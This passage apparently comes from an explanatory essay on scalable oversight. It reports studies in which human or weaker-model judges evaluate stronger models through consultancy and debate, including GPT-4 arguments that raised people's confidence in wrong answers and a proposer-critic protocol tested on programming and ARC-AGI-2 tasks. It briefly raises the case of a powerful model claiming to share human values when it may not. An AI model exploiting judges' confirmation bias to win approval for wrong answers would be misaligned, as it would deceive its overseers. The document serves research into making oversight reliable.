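People also bring opinions to the task, including opinions about the consultant. In the first of two studies in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a language model they knew was usually right. They were right 71% of the time after questioning it, compared with 75% for the model's own direct answers. Reading arguments for both answers first did not make participants more accurate overall, but an unplanned analysis found that it did when the model's answer was wrong. This resembles the benefit of an opponent in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

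In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, so participants only had to believe it. In most of the others, they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from what it said. A consistently wrong model would give them fewer contradictions to notice and less correct information to use.

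The second study gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 had chosen an answer to each question and written an argument for it, and its answers were right 75% of the time. After reading its argument, participants spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. On average, this made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The same happened in a later group who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

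The researchers suggest that participants found support for some of GPT-4's claims and took that as support for GPT-4's conclusion. That mistake would be easy to make with the argument for Saturn, because its facts about the bulge are all true.

Participants were right 73% or 74% of the time, depending on whether they also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. Ten people who did the same research without help from AI were right 73% of the time, and two of them scored higher than all 106 of the others. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but there is no sign that the consultant helped.

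Having judges do their research before they see the model's answer may not be enough of a remedy, because they can often guess what the model would say. *Confirmation bias* calls this "implicit consultancy" and gives the example of an evaluator deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it says it shares human values. The evaluator knows what the model will claim and may already be inclined to believe it. The researchers therefore advise designers to test a protocol on judges who expect the model to be right, and to check whether it does better than accepting the model's answers.

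### A critic that may agree

In open debate as Kenton and colleagues ran it, one side still had to oppose the model's preferred answer even when that answer was right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removes this requirement. A proposer model writes its own solution and argues for it. A critic, usually as capable as the proposer, decides whether to agree, so both can win. A weaker judge then rules on the solution. The paper compares this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

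The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. They scored judges separately on recognising correct and incorrect solutions, then averaged the two scores to get a measure called macro-F1. If 80% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 80% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 44%. The table also shows how often judges did their own checks when they reached a correct verdict.

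| Speakers and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
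| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, though with a simpler prompt the gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points. The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. Where the critic helped, the judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input on which a program would fail.

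The gains seem to depend on the critic being better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and on the judge checking what the critic says. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked less once there was a critic, and summarised its opinion as if it were testimony. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment cannot show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

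Before using a critic, a designer can measure both conditions on problems with known answers. Confirming that the critic is better at checking solutions than at writing them is not enough, since this was true in all five pairings. A single critique seems to be enough, because when it helped, further rounds of argument hardly changed the verdicts. Those rounds might still be useful for training.

On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap with debate. A second consultant helped much more in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, who assigned the two consultants opposite answers. Speakers who choose their own answers may agree on the same wrong one. If a designer lets them choose, at least one should be assigned to examine the other's answer.

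In this protocol, the critic decides whether to agree before it makes any speech, so it writes its objections already knowing its verdict. Its speech is therefore not a record of how it reached that verdict, even though it chose the verdict freely. A judge can still find out whether an objection is correct by checking the input on which the program supposedly fails.
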